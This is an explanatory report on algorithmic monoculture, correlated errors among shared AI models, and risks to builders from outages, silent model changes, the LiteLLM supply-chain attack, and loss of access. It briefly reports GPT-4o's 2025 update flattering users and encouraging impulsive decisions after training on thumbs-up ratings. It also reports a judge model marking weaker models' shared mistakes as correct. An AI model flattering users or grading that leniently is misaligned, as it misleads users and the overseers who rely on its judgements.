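The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks open models threaten the leading companies less than they appear to, because those companies also keep making any given level of ability cheaper to run (*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, 2026).

At the early rate of decline, much of the fall in a new ability's price happens before an open rival arrives. The price falls by about three quarters in four months, the shorter estimate of the open models' lag, and by about 94 percent if the lag is eight months.

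The leaders' advantage now depends on selling the newest abilities, and customers pay far more in total for these than they pay the leading Chinese companies. According to Interconnects, closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible while open models catch up on the old ones. If customers stopped needing the newest abilities, most work would move to cheap models that many companies can supply, and the leaders would struggle to pay for their next training runs.

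## Do applications that share a model make the same mistakes?

Customers can choose among several models of similar quality, but thousands of applications run on the same few. If those applications make the same mistakes, then when one fails a person, the others may fail that person too.

Suppose five employers use software to screen job applications, and each wrongly rejects 10 percent of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the same good applicant is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five rely on one model that gives them the same answer, the chance is 1 in 10. The table shows the outcomes for 100,000 good applicants who apply to all five.

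| Wrong rejections per applicant | Applicants, independent errors | Applicants, one shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59,049 | 90,000 |
| 1 | 32,805 | 0 |
| 2 | 7,290 | 0 |
| 3 | 810 | 0 |
| 4 | 45 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Total wrong rejections | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Each employer's error rate is the same in both columns, so an audit of any single employer would show no difference. The total number of wrong rejections is also the same. With a shared model, more good applicants are never wrongly rejected, but the number rejected by every employer rises from one to 10,000.

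Researchers call it *systemic failure* when every system a person deals with fails them. They call reliance on one model, or on very similar ones, a *monoculture*, by analogy with farms that all plant the same crop. Real systems fall somewhere between making independent mistakes and making identical ones, and it has proved difficult to measure where. A shared model also spreads attacks and outages, which are a separate problem.

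### How a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions

A monoculture can hurt employers as well as applicants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that firms can hire worse people after they all switch from their own judgement to the same, more accurate algorithm. In the paper's main model, two firms with one job each rank the same candidates. Each firm can use its own human ranking, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm's ranking, which is the same for both firms. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

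1. If both firms use the algorithm, whichever hires second gets the algorithm's second choice.
2. With an equally accurate human ranking, that firm would usually do better. If the human's favourite differs from the algorithm's, the firm gets a first choice, which is on average better than a second choice. If the favourites are the same, it gets a second choice either way.
3. If the algorithm is accurate enough to outweigh this advantage, each firm prefers it whatever the other does.
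4. A firm with a more accurate ranking is also more likely to take the best candidate, which leaves less for its rival. When the algorithm is only a little better than people, the harm that the firms do to each other exceeds what they gain in accuracy.

For example, suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Human rankings put the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm's rankings do so 60 percent of the time. These figures come from the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings that the paper also uses. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability, here by 2 for people and by 2.2 for the algorithm. The average value of a firm's hire is then as follows.

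| | Rival uses a human ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human ranking | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 64.1 | 61.9 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it. Each then averages 61.9, compared with 62.1 if neither had adopted it.

The loss in this example is tiny, and the losses in published examples are also small. In one, the firms' hires were worth about 4 percent less in total. In another, with three firms, the average value fell from 0.552 to 0.551. The effect also depends on the kind of error in the rankings. Under one common model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference. With 15 candidates and a certain kind of random error, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival. An algorithm that is much better than people improves hiring even when every firm uses it.

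Later work has put limits on the damage. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, describe a proof that when firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the total value of their hires is at least half of the best possible, and usually much closer to it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound for a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to seriously threaten overall welfare there. These results give employers little reason to worry, but the total value of hires does not reflect what happens to people whom every employer rejects.

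### Shared data and shared models

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether systems that share components fail the same people. They divided the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems' errors were independent. A ratio of 1 means the systems fail the same people no more often than they would by chance. In the hiring example, the shared model has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.00001, or 10,000.

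To study shared data, the team trained models to make different predictions about the same people. From US census records, for instance, one model predicted whether a person had a job, another their income relative to the poverty line, and a third whether they had health insurance. The team compared models that all learned from the same records with models that each learned from a separate sample of the same population. Across three datasets and four types of model, sharing records generally led to more systemic failure, although error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions. There were exceptions, and the difference shrank as the samples grew.

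The failures also clustered on individuals more than on racial groups. In the census data, the ratio for racial groups stayed close to 1, while the ratio for individuals was higher. An audit that compared only average results by race would therefore have missed most of the clustering.

The results for shared foundation models were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues built systems to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, either by adapting OpenAI's image model CLIP or by training from scratch. The systems trained from scratch failed on the same pictures most often, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suggest that these systems had learned the quirks of one photo collection, while CLIP's much broader training data kept the adapted systems from doing so.

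The method of adaptation mattered more consistently. For both images and text, systems that kept the foundation model fixed and trained only a small final layer had more failures in common than systems that fine-tuned the whole model. But systems adapted with a method that left 99.92 percent of the text model's parameters unchanged had about as few failures in common as fully fine-tuned ones, so the number of shared parameters is a poor predictor of shared mistakes. The models were small by current standards, and each system did a different task. The shared column of the hiring table is a closer match for five employers that send similar instructions to one large model than for these experiments.

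### Commercial systems that fail on the same cases

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, analysed the recorded answers of deployed commercial services from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM on 11 datasets. The tasks were to recognise emotions in faces, spoken commands, or positive and negative opinions in text, and three services competed on each. The table compares the share of cases that all three got wrong with the share expected if their errors were independent.

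| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces (AFNET) | 28%, 32%, 36% | 3.2% | 17.8% |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Opinions in text (YELP) | 4%, 11%, 49% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Opinions in text (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

The measured rate was higher on all 11 datasets, and often about half the error rate of the best service. In those cases, when the best service failed someone, there was a roughly even chance that the other two failed them as well.

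Improvements to one service did little for the people whom all three services had failed. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's service got 303 more WAIMAI cases right overall. Among the cases that both competitors got wrong, it corrected 78 but began getting 78 others wrong, so the number of systemic failures did not change. Across all the datasets, cases that both competitors had failed made up 27 percent of those a service could have corrected, but only about 10 percent of those it did correct.

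Toups and colleagues could not tell whether the services shared data or components, because the companies disclosed so little. They also found that, on 656 photographs of skin lesions, two dermatologists succeeded and failed on the same images more than two AI models did. But for the darkest skin tones, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and for the lightest, 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone. A fair test of monoculture in AI has to compare it with the decisions people would otherwise make, which may not be independent either.

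### How different are the models from different companies?

The largest comparison of language models' mistakes is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On 14,042 questions from the HELM leaderboard, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a harder set of 12,032 questions, with 349 models, most of them open, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

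Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, but only by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the other leaderboard. On HELM, accuracy made a larger difference. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often there and 5 points more often on the other leaderboard. So the best models from rival companies, which customers are most likely to compare, also tend to make the most similar errors. This may be partly because good models mainly miss questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as equally wrong.

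*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match. It was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. If three forecasters' errors are equally large and correlate at 0.77, averaging their forecasts reduces the error variance by only about 15 percent. At 0.2, which earlier research found typical for people, averaging would reduce it by 53 percent.

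The comparison with people probably exaggerates the gap. The human figure comes from different questions, and some of the correlation is unavoidable because all forecasters face the same unpredictable events. Two perfect forecasters would both give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads, so their errors would be identical on every toss. All three models also overestimated the chance that an event would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is stronger evidence of a common fault.

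Spiro also checked whether these errors had spread to people on the forecasting site Metaculus. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, the crowd's forecasts moved towards the models', but only as much as one would expect from people learning the truth. The test had about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out a small influence.

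AI agents that make the same choice in a market can cause trouble even if the choice is sensible. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated 50 companies that used AI agents to book trucks from 20 carriers for 30 days. On the first day, agents built on OpenAI's GPT sent up to 76 percent of their requests to one carrier, which was also the most common first choice of agents built on Claude and Gemini. That carrier combined a low price with high reliability, but it couldn't carry everyone's goods. Its price then rose, and some of the demand moved to other carriers, including new ones without ratings. A one-day experiment would have missed these changes, which undid much of the agreement.

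Models differ more on work that leaves room for judgement. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each analyse the same data 20 times to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In an earlier study, 73 research teams had done the same task. Claude Code tried an average of 53 statistical models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. Claude Code used logistic regression, a method for yes-or-no outcomes, in 70 percent of its runs, and Codex almost never did. Codex's methods varied about as much as the human teams' and Claude Code's varied more, but both agents' estimates were broadly in line with the human teams'.

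The evidence that models are similar is strongest for questions with one right answer, and most of it comes from models that companies have since replaced. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for the leading models of late 2026.

### How much of the agreement is just difficulty?

All these measurements compare how often models agree with an estimate of how often independent systems would, and the choice of that baseline can change the result. Suppose two models each get 20 percent of questions wrong. If their errors are independent across all questions, both should be wrong on 4 percent. But if half the questions are easy and neither model misses any of those, each must miss 40 percent of the hard half. Even if their errors on the hard questions are independent, both will be wrong on 16 percent of that half, or 8 percent of all questions. That is twice the first estimate, although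 the models have no fault in common.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, estimating the difficulty of each question with item response theory. Accounting for difficulty removed most of the excess agreement between models, and for some pairs the excess became slightly negative.

Jo and colleagues' data cannot separate questions that are hard from questions that models miss because they share a weakness, so they do not conclude that monoculture is a myth. Their method counts a question as hard if many models get it wrong, even when the cause is the same gap in their training data, and the results then do not show the monoculture. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed almost unrelated, though they very likely share designs and data. The similarity became visible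 when other companies' models were added. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any amount of agreement.

Some evidence suggests that difficulty is only part of the explanation. In the facial emotion data, Toups and colleagues found that all three services failed more often on pictures that human judges disagreed about, but also failed on some that nearly all judges labelled the same way. Difficulty alone could explain the commercial results only if about a quarter of the cases were roughly 3.5 times harder than average.

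When every system fails the same person, the cause makes no difference to that person, but it does affect the remedy. A developer can fix a gap in the data, whereas no mixture of models will work on a picture too blurred for anyone to read.

### Does monoculture leave more people out?

Hedden and Raghavan examine three objections to monoculture and conclude it is less harmful than critics suppose. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper and the reanalysis of the leaderboards.

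The best-known objection, illustrated in the hiring table, is that a shared model shuts some people out completely. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is roughly fixed. In the table, by contrast, each employer accepts everyone its software approves. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, 10 will go without whether or not the employers share a ranking. A shared ranking doesn't mean that one rejection leads to rejection everywhere, because the runner-up at one firm is next in line at another.

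Firms that rank candidates differently can also leave out the same person repeatedly. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C and leave out B, who is second on both lists. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they leave out B again. Whether a monoculture is more likely to shut out a whole social group depends on the algorithms. If every possible algorithm puts some group at the bottom, sharing one guarantees that a group is excluded. If none does, sharing one prevents this, but a mixture might still exclude a group by accident.

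The hiring simulations by Kim and colleagues support both sides, depending on whether the number of places is fixed. The researchers had 20 language models score real résumés for the same job and let each firm interview its top quarter of applicants. When all the firms shared one model, they interviewed the same people, and 75 percent of applicants got no interview. When 20 firms each chose a model at random, about 20 percent got none. If the firms had picked applicants at random, 0.3 percent would have got none.

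Kim and colleagues then simulated a market in which 30 firms each hired one person from a pool of 60 applicants, so the number of people hired was fixed. When all the firms shared one model, the applicants who got jobs ended up at firms they liked better, because a favoured applicant had many offers to choose from. The firms did worst when they shared one model picked at random and best when each used the latest model from one of several companies. The latest models tended to agree with each other, but they were also more accurate than the rest, which had a larger effect on how well the firms did.

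The philosopher Kathleen Creel, a co-author of two of the earlier studies, argues that being considered by a human recruiter is an opportunity in itself, and that employers should spread it among more people. Hedden and Raghavan answer that an interview is usually worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, though they concede it can bring practice or confidence.

Another objection concerns people's control over their own prospects. When applicants face a single algorithm, they might find it easier to game, but those it rejects might have nowhere else to try. Hedden and Raghavan think a shared algorithm could therefore either increase or reduce people's control. Separate algorithms give an advantage to people who can send out many applications, and these people are often better off to begin with. In Kim's simulation, applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times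 as likely to be hired if the firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely if they all used one model.

The objection Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is that several independent judgements contain more information than one. In their simulations of hiring from 1,000 candidates, firms with separate, equally accurate algorithms hired better people than firms that shared one. A shared system can also fail to learn that a candidate is good, because after a poor first impression no firm gives them another chance, whereas firms with separate systems might. In simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, separate algorithms again did better than an ordinary monoculture.

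The best hires in both experiments, however, came from a monoculture in which every firm used the averaged or pooled information from all the separate algorithms. Hedden and Raghavan admit that this may not be practical, since someone would first have to collect every firm's information.

Their reply to the exclusion objection works best where places are limited and each person can take only one, as with jobs, college places and, roughly, mortgages. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. Many uses of foundation models have no such limit. If three transcription services all fail to understand someone's accent, or three diagnostic tools miss the same tumour, nobody else gets a better result. In such cases, shared errors increase the number of people whom every system fails.

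### What can diversity achieve?

Creel suggests that employers add some randomness to their screening. In the hiring example, suppose that each employer accepts a random tenth of the applicants its model rejects. A good applicant whom the shared model rejects then has a 59 percent (0.9⁵) chance of being rejected by all five employers, so the share of good applicants rejected by all five falls from 10 to 5.9 percent. However, each employer also accepts a tenth of the applicants the model was right to reject, which leads to extra interviews or poorer hires.

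Where many people can pass, mixing models from several companies works much better than using a single model. In Kim's résumé experiment, the rate fell from 75 to about 20 percent, and some of the remaining 20 percent may have been unsuited to the job. The benefit is much smaller when developers use one model to check another. If two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, comparing their answers will reveal only 40 percent of their joint mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging weaker models overstated their accuracy, particularly if they came from its own company, because it marked mistakes as correct when it would have made them too.

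In the freight simulation, mixing GPT, Claude and Gemini agents had no clearly detectable effect on how far business concentrated on a few carriers, because the agents had much the same preferences. Shuffling the order of the list of carriers had no clearly detectable effect either. Showing the agents each carrier's remaining capacity cut the concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' gains.

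Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether a developer can use a single dataset to build several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. The answer depends on the source of the errors.

Some errors come from chance in training, such as the random values a model starts with, and training again with fresh random choices can help. A learning method is *replicable* if, given the same random choices, it nearly always produces the same model from different samples of data. For such methods, Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of every model failing on a given case shrinks exponentially with the number of models.

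Other errors come from the data, and retraining on the same data can't remove them. Suppose a group makes up one in 1,000 people. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37 percent chance of containing nobody from that group, in which case no model trained on it has data about the group. If five models each get their own sample of 1,000, the chance that all five samples miss the group is 0.7 percent, the same as for one shared sample of 5,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data developers need grows in proportion to the logarithm of how rare they want such failures to be.

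These proofs concern simple yes-or-no classifiers. No developer would pay to train five leading language models from scratch just to make their errors differ. Using models from several companies is a cheaper way to get some variety, but the companies train on much of the same public text, so gaps in that text are likely to show up in all their models. For a language with few speakers or a rare disease, collecting more examples may help more than adding another provider.

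Companies and regulators also need to know when a shared failure exists. A single employer or hospital cannot see what others have decided, and has little reason to fix a problem that it only partly causes. New York City requires companies to have their hiring algorithms audited, but auditing one company at a time cannot show that several reject the same people. Leaderboards already record many models' answers to the same questions, and Kim and colleagues propose that leaderboard operators publish, alongside each model's score, how closely its errors match those of other models.

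## What happens when a shared model is attacked, changed or withdrawn?

Applications that share a model tend to make similar mistakes, and they can also fail together when nothing is wrong with the model. Lodger, the invented company whose assistant answers tenants' questions, needs the provider's servers to be running and the model to behave as it did when Lodger tested it. It also needs connecting software that it did not write and permission to use the model. A failure at any of these points can affect thousands of other applications at the same time.

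### Outages

Anthropic's Claude had two outages on 13 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day*, which takes its times from Anthropic's incident reports. For about two hours, people had trouble logging in to Claude's website and to Claude Code. The second outage lasted two and a half hours and also affected the *API*, the connection through which other companies' software calls the model. Lodger's assistant would probably have kept working through the first outage but not the second.

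A separate Microsoft 365 outage that day broke the link that lets Claude search a user's mail and calendar. Each extra service an application needs gives it another way to fail. If it needs three services that each work 99.5 percent of the time, independently of one another, it will be down for about 130 hours a year, compared with 44 if it needed only one.

The usual protection against outages is a second provider. If two providers are each down 0.5 percent of the time and their outages are independent, both will be down together for about 13 minutes a year. But a shared cause that takes both down 0.05 percent of the time adds more than four hours a year.

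ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on the morning of 3 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an unspecified infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, reported a failure at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to the "compute partners" it had affected. Nobody has confirmed a common cause. Coincidence is more likely than the timing suggests, because all three companies are busiest at similar hours. But AI companies also rent computing power from the same few suppliers, so a developer who uses two providers may still depend on one data centre.

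### Changes under the same name

A provider can change a model without changing its name. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to update GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had combined several changes that each looked good alone. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery.

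OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the few users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and went ahead with the release. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

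That update changed OpenAI's own product. A builder that uses the API can usually ask for a fixed, dated version of a model, which protects it from such updates until the provider retires that version. But a model can also get worse when its parameters stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude:

| Fault | Began | What users saw | Anthropic's correction |
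|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | Fixed on 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
| A wrong setting on servers that use Google's chips | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | Reversed on 2 September |
| New code exposed a hidden fault in other software | Late August | Worse answers, because the system sometimes dropped the most probable token | Reversed on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |

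The first fault initially affected 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic then raised the share to 16 percent in the worst hour. Once a user's message had gone to the wrong server, later ones tended to go there too, so the fault affected some people much more than others.

Customers who bought the same model through a cloud company were mostly unaffected. At its peak, the routing fault affected 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon and less than 0.0004 percent through Google, and the other two faults did not affect those services.

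Anthropic took about a month to find the causes. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed random. A small developer whose product relied on the model might notice a few more complaints than usual and look for the fault in its own software.

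Builders that use a provider's ready-made software as well as its model are exposed to more of its changes. Between March and April 2026, three changes made Claude Code worse, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. One reduced how long the model reasoned by default. Another was an instruction to keep answers short, which had passed several weeks of internal testing. The changes did not affect the API, but they did affect the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit that developers use to build their own agents.

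### Compromised components

LiteLLM is a free software library that lets a program send requests to many companies' models in the same format. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of it containing code that stole passwords and access keys. They probably got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used and that attackers had already compromised.

The Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry from which developers install such libraries, counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says PyPI quarantined them 2 hours and 32 minutes after upload. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because PyPI carried out the quarantine.

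One victim was Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to produce training data for companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor told Nolan (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. The Next Web (2026) reports that the stolen data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people, though such figures come from court filings and the hackers' claims. An attack on a small library that connects to these companies' models had therefore also reached one of their suppliers.

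Developers use libraries like LiteLLM partly so that they can switch easily if one provider fails, but LiteLLM had itself become a shared point of failure.

Applications can inherit security weaknesses from the model they are built on. The same weakness often exists in other models, so changing provider may not remove it.

### Losing access

Providers regularly retire old models because running them takes up chips that newer models could use. Builders then have to do the work of switching to another model on the provider's schedule, as they did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service less than five months after releasing it.

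A provider can also cut off a particular customer. In June 2025 the head of Windsurf, which makes a programming assistant, said Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice before withdrawing nearly all its direct access to several Claude models. OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf at the time, and Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. This resembles the conflict Vipra and Korinek warned of between a provider and the builders it competes with.

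A government caused the largest recent loss of access. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. They also ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

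Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions under different laws. The California court struck down one designation in August because the law behind it concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, under a law that covers any person who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. The dissenting judge thought the word should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, and warned that the government could now punish any contractor for enforcing restrictions that officials disliked.

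The appeals ruling matters to any company that supplies a model as a service. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges gave weight to Anthropic's theoretical ability to update the software, even though the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* argues that the government could designate other software suppliers as supply chain risks for the same reason, since most can send updates or cut off a customer that does not pay.

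The department gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in department work. The scope of the ban is unclear. A contractor may be breaking the rule without knowing it if its accounting tool, or other software its staff use, runs on Claude. According to National Law Review, some contractors are likely to drop Anthropic's products entirely to be safe. A software company that never dealt with the department could therefore lose customers because its product uses Claude.

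The restrictions remain in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government asked the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

### The case for relying on one supplier

A shared supplier may still be safer on average. In an invented example, 10,000 builders each run their own model, and each has a 2 percent chance of a serious failure in any year, so about 200 fail each year. If they all use one provider with a 0.5 percent chance of failure, all 10,000 fail together about once every 200 years, which averages 50 failures a year. Each builder is better off with the shared provider, but a hospital system or a government might prefer 200 scattered failures every year to a rare failure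 that hits all 10,000 at once.

A provider could plausibly achieve a lower failure rate because it can afford specialist security staff and see attacks on all its customers, while most builders can do neither. It can also fix a fault for everyone at once, as OpenAI did when it restored the previous version of GPT-4o for hundreds of millions of people in about a day. If thousands of companies had been running their own copies of a faulty model, each would have had to learn of the problem and install the fix.

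Popular software also has more people looking for faults. PyPI received 13 reports from users about the malicious LiteLLM versions, the first 79 minutes after the upload. PyPI could then stop all further downloads in one step, but it could not recover the stolen keys, so every affected company had to replace its own.

Central repair works best when the fault is obvious. Anthropic's 2025 faults lasted for weeks because most answers were still good and the company's tests could not tell a slight decline from ordinary variation. Central repair also does little about harm already done. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish between stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. OpenAI's rollback stopped the flattery, but it did not correct the advice people had already received. Anthropic reset its subscribers' usage limits after the Claude Code problems, a modest form of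 compensation.

### What builders do to protect themselves

Builders can combine several kinds of protection, and none of them works against every failure.

| Failure | A second provider | The same model from another seller | Fixed versions | A downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Helps, unless both share a cause | Often helps | No help | Helps, if the builder's own servers work |
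| Update that changes behaviour | Helps once someone notices | No help | Helps until the version retires | Helps |
| Fault in running the model | Helps once someone notices | Helped in 2025 | No help | Helps, but the builder can make its own mistakes |
| Compromised component | No help if both connect through it | No help | Helps, if chosen before the attack | No help |
| Provider ends access | Helps | Sometimes helps | No help | Helps |
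| Government ban | Helps, if the ban names one provider | No help | No help | Helps, unless the ban covers that model |

Hopkins and colleagues judge that AI supply chains generally lack backups and interchangeable parts. Figures on how many applications can switch providers are scarce. Developers install LiteLLM, a library for calling models from different providers, 15 to 20 million times a week, so many of them write software that could call a second provider. Far fewer may be ready to use one, because they would have to adapt their product to both models and readapt it whenever either changes.

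PyPI calculates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations during the attack took the newest version instead of a fixed one. The share of companies that did so could be quite different, because one company's automated tests may install a library hundreds of times a day. People who used LiteLLM's official packaged server were safe because it specifies an exact version of each component.

PyPI also advises developers to wait a few days before installing new releases. The attack on LiteLLM and a similar one on another library, telnyx, each lasted less than four hours, so a three-day wait would have avoided both. But if everyone waited, fewer users would notice an attack, and detection would depend more on the security researchers who scan new releases. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI recommends installing those immediately.

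### What providers tell builders

Builders can plan for these failures only if they know something about the model and the company that developed it. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers from 0 to 100 on what they publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and how people use their models after release.

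Part of the fall may come from a change in method. The team revised its criteria for the first time since 2023 and added companies it had not scored before, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes the change in criteria but also reports large drops for individual companies, such as Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31.

The 13 companies fell into three groups, with scores of around 75, 35 and 15, and IBM scored highest, according to Stanford University (2025). The four that sell mainly to other businesses did much better overall. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that they averaged about five times as many points as the rest on questions about how they made their models. Business customers may be better at demanding such information, though four companies are too few to be sure.

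The European Union's AI Act makes some disclosure compulsory. Since August 2025 it has required providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that intend to build on them, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must let a builder understand what the model can and cannot do and meet its own legal duties. The Act's list of minimum contents includes:

- the tasks the model is meant for, and the provider's rules on acceptable use
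- the release date, the licence, the type of network and the number of parameters
- the form and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the tools and instructions a builder needs to integrate the model
- the type and origin of the training data

The EU AI Act exempts models released under a free and open licence with public parameters, unless they pose systemic risk, which it presumes above a certain amount of training compute. Providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the authorities, not to builders. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

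The list would help Lodger choose a model, but it does not require a provider to say how long a version will remain available, how often the service may fail, or how much warning customers will get before an update. Lodger would have to negotiate those terms in its contract.
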